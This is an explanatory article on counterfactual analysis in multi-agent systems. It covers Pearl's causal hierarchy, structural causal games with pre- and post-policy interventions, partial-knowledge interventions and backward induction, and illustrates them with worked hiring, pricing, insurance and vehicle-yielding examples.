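# Counterfactual analysis of strategic agents: safety, fairness and explanation in multi-agent systems

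## What does it mean to ask what other agents would have done?

Counterfactual analysis of strategic agents is the study of what would have happened if one of several decision-makers that affect one another had acted differently, or if something around them had changed. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. They are strategic because each considers what the others will do when choosing how to act.

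A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under some change, given what did happen. People often rely on such claims when they talk about causes and blame. In 1973, David Lewis published a theory that "c caused e" means roughly "without c, e would not have happened", and philosophers took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how decades of debate have since cast doubt on any simple version of it.

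Counterfactual claims are harder to pin down when they involve several agents. If a union had asked for less, the employer might have settled at once, or might have taken the lower demand as a sign of weakness and held out. To say how the dispute would have ended, we must first say how the employer would have responded, which can mean more than one thing. We need some game theory, which describes how agents choose, and some causal modelling, which describes what follows from a change, to distinguish these meanings.

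### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game specifies the agents, the actions available to each, what each can observe before acting, and the payoff each receives from every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probabilities, in each situation it can observe. For example, "charge 8" is an action, while "charge whatever the competitor charges" is a strategy, which covers even prices the competitor never sets. A strategy profile contains one strategy for every agent, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

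*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these terms with a hiring game. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The two temperaments are equally likely in the paper's worked case. A firm's automated hiring system receives the worker's education as input but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

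In one equilibrium, the worker never studies and the system hires applicants without a degree. The worker has no reason to study, since the job comes without it, and the firm, which can't tell the types apart, averages 0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting. In another, the worker always studies, and the system hires every graduate but makes offers to non-graduates at most three times in five. A lazy worker then nets 3 by studying and can expect at most 3 by not studying. In a third, only hard workers study, and they do so half the time. The worker's average payoff is 5 in the first equilibrium, 3.5 in the second and 4 in the third. So knowing all the payoffs and assuming that everybody chooses well may not be enough to determine what the agents do. Hammond and colleagues don't require that assumption, and also allow for agents who settle for a payoff close to the best.

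### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) puts association at the bottom. One question at this level is how much more likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss, which records of past purchases are enough to answer. Association is usually written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that one has observed *x*.

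The middle level concerns interventions, in which somebody sets a variable, or the rule that produces it, from outside the system. Pearl's example is "What happens if we double the price?" We cannot answer this from sales records alone, because earlier price rises happened under particular market conditions, and customers may react differently to a price imposed under other conditions. The notation P(*y* | do(*x*)) means the probability of *y* when somebody sets *x* rather than merely observes it.

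Counterfactuals are at the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Suppose Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? This question is about one person and uses his actual history as evidence. A controlled experiment does not answer this kind of question, because we cannot give patients a drug and also observe the same patients as if they had never received it. Interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past, a distinction that *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also draws. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also predict outcomes and the effects of interventions, but no amount of observation can determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions.

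### The three steps

The standard tool for the top level is the structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent influences from outside the model and are its only source of randomness, so fixing their values determines all the other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

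Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden as an example in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. A sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Rain is the noise variable. Today the sprinkler was on and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off?

1. Update beliefs about the noise. The sprinkler never runs in the rain, so it did not rain today.
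2. Change the model. Replace the sprinkler's equation with "off".
3. Predict. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green.

The same garden shows how the three levels differ. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer rain and be certain that the grass will be green. Someone who disconnects the sprinkler on a random day should expect green grass with probability 0.3. Today the sprinkler was on, so if someone had disconnected it, the grass would not have been green. This last answer differs from the second because the first step is to infer today's weather from the evidence, and the imagined day keeps that weather. Counterfactual answers require the exact equations, which Hammond, Everitt and colleagues concede are often hard to determine in practice.

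Prices show the same pattern. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1995) models a small market for coffee and tea. Demand for coffee falls by 1.8 units for each dollar added to its price. The price of coffee rises by half a dollar for each extra unit demanded, and demand for tea rises by one unit for each dollar added to the price of coffee. On average, coffee costs $5, and households want 10 units of coffee and 8 of tea.

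If an analyst observes a coffee price of $7, expected demand for coffee is 9.66 units, barely below average, because a high price is a sign that households want coffee more than usual. If a government imposes the $7 price, it is no longer a sign of high demand, and expected demand drops to 6.40. If the analyst first observes tea demand of only 4 units and then asks what coffee demand would have been under an imposed price of $7, the answer falls to 5.13. This is because weak demand for tea suggests that coffee is cheap, which in turn suggests that underlying demand for coffee is weak.

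Balke and Pearl describe a firing squad in which a captain signals, the riflemen shoot and a prisoner dies. Suppose we ask whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob, one of the riflemen, had not fired. Under the three steps, Bob's actual shot is evidence that the captain signalled. We then change only whether Bob fires, so the other riflemen still shoot and the prisoner still dies. We do not infer that Bob held his fire because the captain gave no signal, which would mean that nobody shot. Philosophers call such counterfactuals non-backtracking, because one does not reason from the supposed change back to its causes.

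The squad contains several people, but they are hardly strategic, because each follows a fixed rule and none revises it on hearing that Bob will not shoot. The households in the coffee market are much the same. Balke and Pearl use a footnote to set aside the case in which economic agents become aware of an intervention and the equations change as a result, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. An analysis of strategic agents has to address that case.

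### A rival's price, its rule and its choice of rule

Two firms sell the same product. Firm A charged 8. Its rival follows the rule "match A's price", so it also charged 8. What would the rival have charged if A had charged 10?

Suppose 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper firm, splitting evenly when prices are equal, and both firms have no costs and set whole-number prices. If the rival's price stays as it was, the rival charges 8. If its pricing rule stays as it was, it matches A's price of 10. If it had known A's price in advance and could have chosen a new rule, it might well have undercut A at 9.

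| Case | Rival's price | Customers pay | A's revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened: A charges 8 | 8 | 8 | 400 | 400 |
| A charges 10, rival's price fixed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| A charges 10, rival's rule fixed | 10 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| A charges 10, rival picks a new rule | 9 | 9 | 0 | 900 |

Would a higher price from A have hurt customers? Not at all, by 2 each, or by 1 each. Would it have paid A? Only if the rival's rule had stayed in place. None of these answers is a mistake in arithmetic. They belong to different questions that happen to share an English sentence. (A backtracking reading would add yet another: perhaps A would have charged 10 only if its costs had risen, and the rival's costs with them. The convention from the firing squad excludes it.)

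The new-rule answer needs the most evidence. Holding the rival's price fixed requires only a record of what it charged, and holding its rule fixed requires knowing the rule. To say what new rule it would have chosen, we must know its payoffs and how it chooses. With the payoffs above, its best reply to 10 is 9. But its best reply to 8 would have been 7, earning 700 instead of the 400 it earned by matching, so the pursuit of revenue cannot explain why it matched. Maybe it had promised its customers to match. If that promise still held, it would have matched at 10 too. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between keeping a rule and choosing a new one in their structural causal games, where questions about a change made after strategies are fixed are "post-policy" and questions about a change the agents know of before choosing are "pre-policy".

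Confusing the two can reverse a forecast, as their model of the British home-insurance market shows. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected customers to be better off on average. The model has two insurers and a customer who already holds a policy with one of them. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. The trouble of switching insurer is equivalent to a £38 loss, and 28 per cent of customers never switch. Before the ban, each insurer offers the other's customers a price of £206 and charges its own £244, the most it can charge without losing those willing to switch.

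If the insurers had extended the £206 offer to everyone, customers would have gained. But the insurers learn of the ban before they set prices. In the model, one then charges everyone £288 and the other £250. Each does better by exploiting the customers who stay put than by attracting new ones with a price it must now offer to all. The average customer's benefit from insurance falls from £52 to about £23. When Hammond and colleagues also remove the cost of switching, both insurers charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72. They describe the model as highly simplified, with one round of pricing and two firms, and it does not estimate what a real ban would do. However, it makes forecasts that ignore the insurers' pricing rules hard to defend.

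### Safety, fairness and explanation

Safety researchers ask whether a harm would have occurred if a given agent had acted differently, and whether an agent stands to gain by causing the harm. Courts ask a version of the first question when they decide whether, more likely than not, an injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. Fairness researchers usually imagine changing a person's protected attribute, such as sex or race, and counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about that person stay the same. With several agents, it also matters how the others would have treated the person. To explain what a group ended up doing, researchers look for the earlier action that made the difference, which may have had its effect entirely through other agents' responses. In all this work, someone has to decide whether to hold fixed the other agents' actions, their decision rules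 or neither, and a verdict of blame can depend on that choice.

### Other uses of the word

Three techniques in computer science are also called "counterfactual" but do something different. Counterfactual regret minimisation is a method for computing strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. A program plays against itself many times. At each decision point, it adds up how much better each alternative action would have done, weighted by how likely chance and the other players were to bring the game to that point. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The method finds good strategies without updating beliefs about what lay behind a particular past event.

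Counterfactual baselines are used to train teams of learning agents that share one reward. To judge an agent's action, the training procedure compares its estimated value with the average value of the actions the agent might have taken instead, while holding the teammates' actions at that moment fixed. This resembles the second row of the pricing table. The comparison provides a training signal, but it does not show how teammates would have behaved had they known of the change.

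"Counterfactual explanations" of a single model's output are statements such as "the bank would have approved the loan had your income been 5,000 higher". Many methods produce them by searching for a small change to the model's input that flips its output. These methods don't require a model of how the applicant's income could have risen, what else would have changed with it, or how the bank might change its lending rule once applicants began to act on the advice.

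## How is a counterfactual computed when agents choose their strategies?

In an ordinary structural causal model, changing one equation leaves the others unchanged, so the model cannot represent a rival firm that hears of a price rise and picks a new pricing rule. Hammond and colleagues address this by starting from an older kind of diagram and making each agent's strategy a variable with its own causes and effects.

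### Drawing the game

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in the early 2000s to represent and solve games compactly. Such a diagram contains chance variables, which are random; decision variables, which the agents choose; and utility variables, which hold the agents' payoffs. Arrows connect the variables and never form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means its value depends on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision variable means the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when choosing.

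The hiring game has five variables: the worker's temperament, the worker's decision whether to study, the firm's decision whether to hire, and a payoff for each side. Temperament has arrows to the worker's decision and to both payoffs. The worker's decision has arrows to the firm's decision and to the worker's payoff, and the firm's decision has arrows to both payoffs. No arrow runs from temperament to the firm's decision, because the hiring system never receives that information.

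Each chance or utility variable comes with a table of probabilities for its values, given the variables that point to it. A decision has no table until an agent supplies one, and that table is the agent's rule for the decision. (An agent with several decisions has a rule for each, and together they make up its strategy.) Once every agent has chosen, multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete course of events *v*:

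P(*v*; *π*) = ∏ P(chance or utility value | its parents) × ∏ *π*(choice | what the agent knows)

Here *π* is the strategy profile, and a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. In the equilibrium where hard workers study half the time and other workers never study, the probability that the worker is hard-working, studies and gets the job is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4.

Some facts follow from the arrows whatever strategies the agents choose. The firm sees only the worker's education, so once we know that education, the firm's rejection gives us no more information about the worker's temperament.

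### Strategies as variables

Hammond and colleagues represent the solving of a game within the model itself, which they call a mechanised game. Game theorists usually treat solving as a separate step outside the model. In a mechanised game, every variable gains a parent called a mechanism variable. For a chance or utility variable, the mechanism variable contains the numbers in that variable's table. For a decision, it contains the agent's rule. Arrows also run from mechanism variables into the rules, because agents take the game and one another into account when choosing their rules.

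The firm's best rule depends on the worker's rule, the share of hard workers and the firm's own payoffs. Once the worker's rule is known, the firm's best rule does not depend on the worker's payoffs. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and the worker's own payoffs. It also depends in a limited way on the share of hard workers, because if nobody is lazy, a rule with a foolish instruction for lazy workers can still be a best response. For agents who play best responses, Hammond and colleagues give a test that finds all such dependencies from the arrows of the original diagram. The test identifies a dependency exactly when some choice of numbers would make it matter.

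The worker's rule and the firm's rule each depend on the other, so these new arrows do form a loop. Standard causal modelling assumes that one can replace one mechanism without disturbing the rest. That assumption fails here because replacing the worker's rule may give the firm reason to change its own.

A rationality relation describes how agents choose. For each decision, it lists the rules that count as rational, given the mechanism variables relevant to that decision. The list must contain at least one rule and may contain many, since agents are often indifferent between rules. For an agent that plays best responses, the list contains every rule with the highest expected payoff. For an agent that settles for a good enough payoff, the list is longer. A strategy profile is a rational outcome of the game if every rule in it is on the list for its decision. When all agents play best responses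 and each makes a single decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

A game may have no rational outcome, in which case causal questions about it have an empty set of answers. In one example that Hammond and colleagues adapt, an agent makes two yes-or-no choices without knowing one when it makes the other. It loses 2 if the choices differ. If they agree, it plays a guessing game against an opponent. If the agent tosses a separate coin for each choice, it can stop the opponent predicting which matching pair it will choose only by setting the odds so that the choices differ at least half the time. It would then do better to settle on one matching pair, but the opponent would exploit that, so there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the agent may toss one coin for both choices, but the framework has agents randomise separately at each decision. Hammond and colleagues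 therefore use sufficient recall, a condition on what agents remember that guarantees an equilibrium.

### The structural causal game

The arrows of an influence diagram only have to represent the probabilities correctly. If they also give correct predictions under interventions, whichever strategies the agents use, the diagram is a causal game and covers interventions, the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy. A structural causal game also covers counterfactuals, the top level. It gives every variable a noise term and makes each chance or utility variable a fixed function of its parents and its noise, while leaving decisions open. Once the agents' strategies are specified, it becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Agents that randomise need noise terms too, so Hammond and colleagues give each agent an independent random draw for every decision rule it might use and every situation it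 might face. The next section examines this assumption.

Post-policy and pre-policy questions differ in the order of the analyst's steps. For a post-policy question, the analyst solves the original game and then changes a variable in the diagram, whereas for a pre-policy question, the analyst changes a mechanism variable and then solves the resulting game. As in the pricing example, agents can still react to a post-policy change, but only by the rules they already have. A change is post-policy if the agents choose their strategies without knowing of it, even if it was planned years ahead.

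The three steps from the sprinkler example now run over equilibria as well as noise:

1. For each equilibrium of the actual game that is compatible with the evidence, update beliefs about the noise.
2. Make the change. If the question is pre-policy, work out the equilibria of the changed game.
3. For each admissible pair of an actual and a counterfactual equilibrium, compute the outcome.

Let *z* be the evidence, *I* the change, *x* the outcome of interest and *e* the noise. The answer is the set

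{ Σₑ P(*x* | *e*; *π′*, *I*) × P(*e* | *z*; *π*) : (*π*, *π′*) admissible }

with one member for each admissible pair, though different pairs may give the same number. The first equilibrium in the pair, *π*, belongs to the actual game and gives the evidence a positive probability. The other, *π′*, belongs to the changed game. A pair is admissible if the two agree on every rule that the change leaves untouched. For a post-policy question that means all of them, so *π′* is simply *π*. For a pre-policy question, someone has to decide which rules count as untouched. (Hammond and colleagues write an integral where this formula has a sum, and add a factor for any randomness that the change itself brings in.)

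A set of answers is less convenient than a single number, but one can still check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or in at least one, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and average the values.

### Six questions about one worker

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this by asking for the worker's expected payoff under six descriptions, two for each level of Pearl's hierarchy. The reader can check every answer from the payoffs alone.

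If a fraction *h* of applicants with some level of education are hard-working, hiring one of them is worth 3*h* − 2(1 − *h*) to the firm on average, and rejecting one is worth −*h*. These are equal at *h* = 1/3, so the firm hires when it thinks the chance of a hard worker is above one third. A job is worth 5 to the worker and studying lowers their payoff by 1 or 2, so they study if the better chance of a job is worth more than that. When the two temperaments are equally likely, this leaves the three kinds of equilibrium from the introduction: nobody studies, half of the hard workers study, or everyone studies. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 7/2 respectively. When nobody studies, the probability *q* that the firm would hire a graduate can be anything from 0 to 1. When half of the hard workers study, the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates.

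There are no other equilibria. If any lazy worker studies, a degree must improve job prospects by at least 2, so all hard workers study as well. At least half of graduates are then hard-working, so the firm hires every graduate. Any non-graduates are lazy and get nothing, so the remaining lazy workers study too. If no lazy worker studies, hard workers can't all study, because the firm would then hire only graduates and lazy workers would study too. Either no hard workers study or half of them do, which is the share that makes the firm indifferent about hiring non-graduates.

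The table gives the recomputed answers. A dash means that the evidence excludes that equilibrium.

| Question | Nobody studies | Some study | Everyone studies | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker studied | – | 4 | 7/2 | 7/2 or 4 |
| The worker's rule is to study always | – | – | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Someone forces the worker to study; the firm's rule is already set | 5*q* − 3/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 | −3/2 or 7/2 |
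| A lottery sends half of workers to study; the firm knows | 17/4 | 17/4 | 17/4 | 17/4 |
| The worker did not study, but suppose they had | 5*q* − 3/2 | 10/3 | – | 7/2 |
| The worker's rule is never to study, but suppose it had been always to study | 7/2 | – | – | 7/2 |

The predictions differ because seeing a degree and knowing the worker's rule are different evidence. A worker can have a degree whether only some workers study or all do, but the rule "always study" occurs only when all do.

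Forcing the worker to study gives no information about temperament, so the average cost is 3/2. If the firm is certain to hire a graduate, the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. When nobody would choose to study, the firm hires a graduate only with probability *q*, and the worker gets 5*q* − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues report the two extremes, −3/2 and 7/2, but *q* can be any probability, so the set also includes every value in between.

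The lottery is a pre-policy change, so the firm knows about it when setting its hiring rule. Because the lottery assigns degrees regardless of who is hard-working, half of graduates and half of non-graduates are hard-working, and the firm hires everyone. The worker's payoff is 5 − (1/2)(3/2) = 17/4. If the same lottery were imposed after the firm had set its rule, the worker would get 15/4 in the equilibrium where some workers study, between 7/4 and 13/4 where all study, and between 7/4 and 17/4 where none do. The worker is therefore never worse off, and usually better off, when the firm knows about the lottery.

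The payoff that a worker who did not study would have received by studying depends on the equilibrium. In the equilibrium where some workers study, the non-graduates are half of the hard workers and all of the lazy ones, so the lack of a degree lowers the probability that this worker is hard-working from 1/2 to 1/3. The firm would have hired them as a graduate, and their expected cost of studying would have been 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, so their expected payoff would have been 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. If nobody studies, the lack of a degree gives no information about the worker's type, and the answer is again 5*q* − 3/2. The published answer of 7/2 is therefore correct only in the equilibrium where nobody studies, and only if *q* = 1.

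Correcting the worked example would not determine *q*. When nobody studies, the firm's treatment of graduates never affects its payoff, so assuming that the firm plays a best response puts no limit on that treatment. Yet a counterfactual about studying depends on exactly this part of the firm's rule. Game theorists have stricter notions of equilibrium for such cases, and Hammond and colleagues carry two of them over to causal games, but neither determines *q* here. Subgame perfection requires best responses in every part of the game that can be solved separately, and the hiring game has no smaller part of that kind. Trembling-hand perfection requires strategies to be best responses when agents occasionally make mistakes. If hard workers make up more than a third of those who study by mistake, the firm should hire graduates, and if they make up less than a third, it should not. The definition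 allows either pattern of mistakes, so it rules out neither *q* = 1 nor *q* = 0.

Even so, some useful claims hold in every equilibrium. Forcing the worker to study without the firm knowing doesn't raise the worker's expected payoff. A worker who did not study would, on average, have done worse by studying. Their average payoff would have fallen from 5 to at most 7/2 in an equilibrium where nobody studies, and from 4 to 10/3 in one where some do.

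More evidence can also rule out equilibria. Suppose the worker did not study and the firm rejected them. This cannot happen when nobody studies, because the firm then hires every non-graduate, or when everyone studies, so only one equilibrium is left. The rejection gives no further information about temperament, so the chance of a hard worker stays at 1/3, and this worker's expected payoff from studying would have been 10/3 instead of the 0 they got. Not studying was the better choice for non-graduates on average, but not for this worker, which is why counterfactuals condition on what happened.

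### Which strategies survive the change?

Under a pre-policy change, agents choose their strategies again. How much should we infer about the equilibrium they would have played from the one they actually played?

Suppose two appliance makers each choose a round or square plug, and both profit if their plugs match. A cable maker chooses a shape without seeing theirs and earns money only if its cables fit. All three follow the rule "choose round". Would the cable maker have chosen round if it had known beforehand about a copper tax that leaves round and square cables equally profitable?

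Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to answer. Under the simplicity principle, the analyst recomputes every strategy after the change. All-round and all-square are both equilibria of the taxed game, so the answer includes both "yes" and "no". This approach ignores the fact that the appliance makers had settled on round, even though a tax on the cable maker could not have influenced their choice.

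Under the closest-possible-world principle, the analyst keeps as many of the actual rules as possible. Hammond and colleagues group together rules that depend on one another in a loop, go through the groups from cause to effect, and keep a group's rules if its set of rational responses is the same in the actual and the counterfactual game. In the plug example, this keeps all three rules, and the answer is "yes". They propose this method because the more obvious one, keeping every rule that is not downstream of the change, would keep the appliance makers' rules but recompute the cable maker's, even though the cable maker's best reply to round plugs is the same with or without the tax.

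This second principle discards equilibria of the changed game that don't fit the rules it keeps. This requires assuming that an agent facing the same list of rational rules would have picked the same one. That is plausible when the rule is an industry standard, but less so when the agent is indifferent between rules. The principle can save work, since the analyst need not solve the whole game again. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless use the simplicity principle in the rest of their paper, because its procedure is easier and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops. The choice of principle makes no difference in the hiring example, because if the firm knows that the worker always studies, every rational rule has it hire graduates, and the worker gets 7/2.

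### What game trees cannot express

Economists usually draw games as trees, with a branch for each move and payoffs at the tips. Any influence diagram can be converted into a tree, and vice versa, and Hammond and colleagues prove that equilibria carry over between them. A tree is therefore enough for finding the equilibria of a small game, but not for answering causal questions.

A tree represents one real-world variable at many points. In the hiring tree, the worker's decision appears twice, once for each temperament, and the firm's appears four times. To intervene on "whether the worker studies", the analyst needs to know which points belong together, which the tree does not show. A tree also puts all events in a single order. An intervention can make a variable depend only on what comes earlier in that order, even when nothing in the world prevents it from depending on something later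 in the order. Some paths also end early, so a variable may have no value on them, and questions about it then have no answer.

Game trees cause the most trouble for counterfactuals. Two trees can give every outcome the same probability under every strategy profile but lead to different answers about what would have happened. The standard method for trees keeps what one has learned about chance events that come before the change and discards what one has learned about those that come after it, so the answer depends on the order in which someone happened to draw the events. Hammond and colleagues point out that moving all randomness to the top of the tree, as a structural causal game does with its noise terms, fixes this. But a tree still has no arrows between strategies, so it can't show which strategies a pre-policy change could affect.

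Subgame perfection, a stricter notion of equilibrium, can also determine more in a diagram than in a game tree. For example, a firm may care only whether a worker has studied, not about the worker's temperament. In the tree, the firm can't tell its "hard-working graduate" point from its "lazy graduate" point, so no branch can be solved separately. The diagram shows that temperament doesn't affect the firm's payoff, so one can solve for the firm's treatment of graduates alone. Subgame perfection then determines what the firm would do with a graduate, even if nobody studies, and the counterfactual about studying no longer depends on an arbitrary *q*.

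Game trees still have an advantage when some branches are much longer than others, for example when one opening move ends the game and another leads to ten more rounds, or when the direction of influence between two variables depends on circumstances. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects games and causal models in another way, starting from a structural causal model and building a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables.

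### Changes that only some agents know about

A change is purely pre-policy if every agent knows of it and purely post-policy if none does. Many real situations fall between the two. For example, a worker may have a second job offer that the firm has not heard of, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it keeps from the worker. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework so that each agent may know of any subset of the changes.

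They begin by breaking interventions down into four basic operations:

- replacing the distribution of a variable in the diagram, for instance by setting it to one value;
- replacing a mechanism variable, such as an agent's rule or the way the agent selects it;
- adding a variable;
- removing a variable.

They prove that each operation is a genuine causal intervention, and that any intervention, however complicated, is some combination of them. (Replacing a distribution amounts to removing the variable and adding it back, so the list is one longer than it has to be. Mishra and colleagues keep the extra item for convenience.)

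A rule that hides degrees from the firm deletes the arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's. This counts as replacing the distribution of the firm's decision with one that ignores education. If both sides know of the rule beforehand, the firm's best strategy no longer depends on the worker's. The firm hires everyone, so nobody studies and the worker gets 5. Deleting the arrow between decisions has also removed an arrow between strategies. Mishra and colleagues call this a side effect and work out from the diagram when it will occur.

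The same scheme covers commitment, where a player binds itself to an action beforehand. In a borrowed two-player example, the first player's best action earns it 2 in the only equilibrium. Its other action earns less against any fixed behaviour of the opponent. But if the first player commits to that other action, the opponent changes its reply and the first player earns 3. To model this, the analyst replaces the first player's rule with the committed action and lets the opponent respond.

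The operations also let a designer check a proposed change against every equilibrium at once. Mishra and colleagues ask what change would make the worker at least as likely to find a job in any equilibrium after it as in any equilibrium before it. Leaving the game unchanged fails this test, because the worker is certain to get a job in two kinds of equilibrium but in the third, where some workers study, gets one with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 17/20 (the paper prints 9/10). Making every worker hard-working, with both sides knowing it, passes the test because the worker would then always be hired. Mishra and colleagues concede that a government can tax or subsidise but can hardly change workers' temperament.

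Mishra and colleagues prove that, when agents know of different changes to a game, one can always arrange the basic operations in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game matches the game at some point in the sequence. This holds even if one agent knows only of change A and another knows only of change B, because the sequence can make A, undo it and then make B. At each stage of the sequence, the analyst finds a rational outcome and fixes the strategies of agents who know of no later change. The published procedure picks this outcome at random from the rational ones, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers. The computation is intractable in general and is practical only for games with few agents, few actions and sparsely connected diagrams.

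Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how partial knowledge can affect the outcome. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both stay silent and two if both betray. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five. Betrayal is the only equilibrium, for a total of four years. Suppose someone promises Alice that both will go free if both stay silent, then withdraws the promise before Bob chooses. In the game Alice sees, mutual silence is an equilibrium alongside mutual betrayal. If she is equally likely to act on either, and Bob still betrays, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. Alice errs because she solves the game as though Bob had heard the same promise. The method specifies which changes each agent knows of, but not what each agent believes the others know.

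## What must be assumed before there is a single answer?

An analyst may know exactly which equilibrium a group of agents played and still be unable to determine what would have happened under a change. If one agent had done something the others thought it would never do, the analyst would need to know what the others would have believed about it when choosing their own moves. The analyst would also need to know how chance or inclination led to an agent's choice on a given occasion, because a strategy specifies only how often the agent acts in a certain way.

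### When a player is surprised

Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game in which players take turns and see every earlier move. It starts by finding the best final move, then the best move before that, and so on back to the start. Pacuit and Roy's lecture slides give a small example in which Ann moves first. If she stops, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives her 1 and him 6. If he continues too, Ann chooses between an outcome worth 7 to her and 5 to Bob and one worth 6 to each. She would take the 7, so Bob would stop to get 6 instead of 5, and Ann therefore stops at once. Both would have been better off with either outcome of Ann's second choice.

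Backward induction implies that Bob would have stopped if Ann had continued, but her move would have contradicted the reasoning behind that result. As Pacuit and Roy point out, Bob would have to conclude either that Ann made a mistake or that she doubts that he is both rational and aware of what she would do at the end. In both cases, their rationality is not common knowledge, which would require that both are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

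Bob's explanation hardly matters here, because continuing can never earn him more than the 6 he gets by stopping. But suppose each player gets 2 if Ann stops at once and 1 if Bob stops, and if both continue, Ann chooses between 3 for each and a loss of 7 for each. By backward induction, both continue and get 3. Suppose also that Ann expects Bob to stop. She then does better to stop first and get 2 instead of 1. If she continued, Bob would think she had made a mistake, because he knows what she expected. If he put the chance of a second mistake above one in five, he would do best to stop. Ann's expectation is then correct and neither player makes a mistake, yet they don't reach the backward induction outcome.

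*Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2001) examines two theorems that appear to contradict each other. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction in games where players see every earlier move, and Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. A player is substantively rational if, for every point in the game, they would choose rationally if they reached it.

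*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out Aumann's model, which contains a set of possible states of the world. Each player knows their own strategy but can only narrow the actual state down to a group of states. When Aumann asks whether Bob would be rational at a point that play never reaches, he holds Bob's knowledge fixed. Bob still knows that Ann would choose the 3 at the end, so he would continue, and Ann, knowing this, continues too.

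Stalnaker instead considers the situation in which Ann has continued, and gives Bob the beliefs he would have there, which may include doubts about Ann that he does not actually have. Halpern attributes the whole disagreement to how the two men interpret the words "if the player were to reach" this point, and constructs a model in which both theorems are true under appropriate assumptions. Both proofs are correct, but the theorems concern different counterfactuals.

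In practice, it matters most whether one mistake makes another more likely. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that in Aumann's framework players need to know that the others are rational at later decisions, but not at earlier ones. Bob can regard Ann's first move as a blunder and still follow backward induction if he is sure she will not blunder again. His confidence is plausible if her finger slipped, but much less so if she has misunderstood the payoffs. Trembling-hand perfection, from the previous section, also assumes that mistakes at different decisions are unrelated.

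Game theorists have disagreed even more widely. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists authors who derive backward induction from common knowledge of rationality, others who find that assumption problematic or inconsistent in games with several moves, and others who consider the standard models incomplete. If a given pair of players behave as predicted, their past play can't show how either would respond to a surprising move, because that move never happens. An analyst who wants to know how Bob would have replied must assume how he would have explained the surprise.

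### A vehicle that yields

A similar problem arises when an agent acts partly at random, even if its strategy is fully known. Suppose an automated vehicle yields to pedestrians with probability 0.8 by day and 0.6 at night, and we see it yield once during the day. These probabilities don't determine whether it would have yielded if it had been night.

Suppose the noise term behind the vehicle's choice has 100 equally likely values, and the vehicle yields by day under 80 of them and at night under 60. The number under which it would yield at both times, *n*, is at most 60, and it is at least 40 because 80 and 60 add up to 40 more than 100. Since the vehicle yielded by day, the actual noise value is one of the 80, so the chance that it would have yielded at night is *n*/80. This can be anything from 40/80 = 0.5 to 60/80 = 0.75.

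| Assumption | Yields at both times | By day only | At night only | Never | Chance it would have yielded at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Independent draws | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Noise monotonicity | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.75 |

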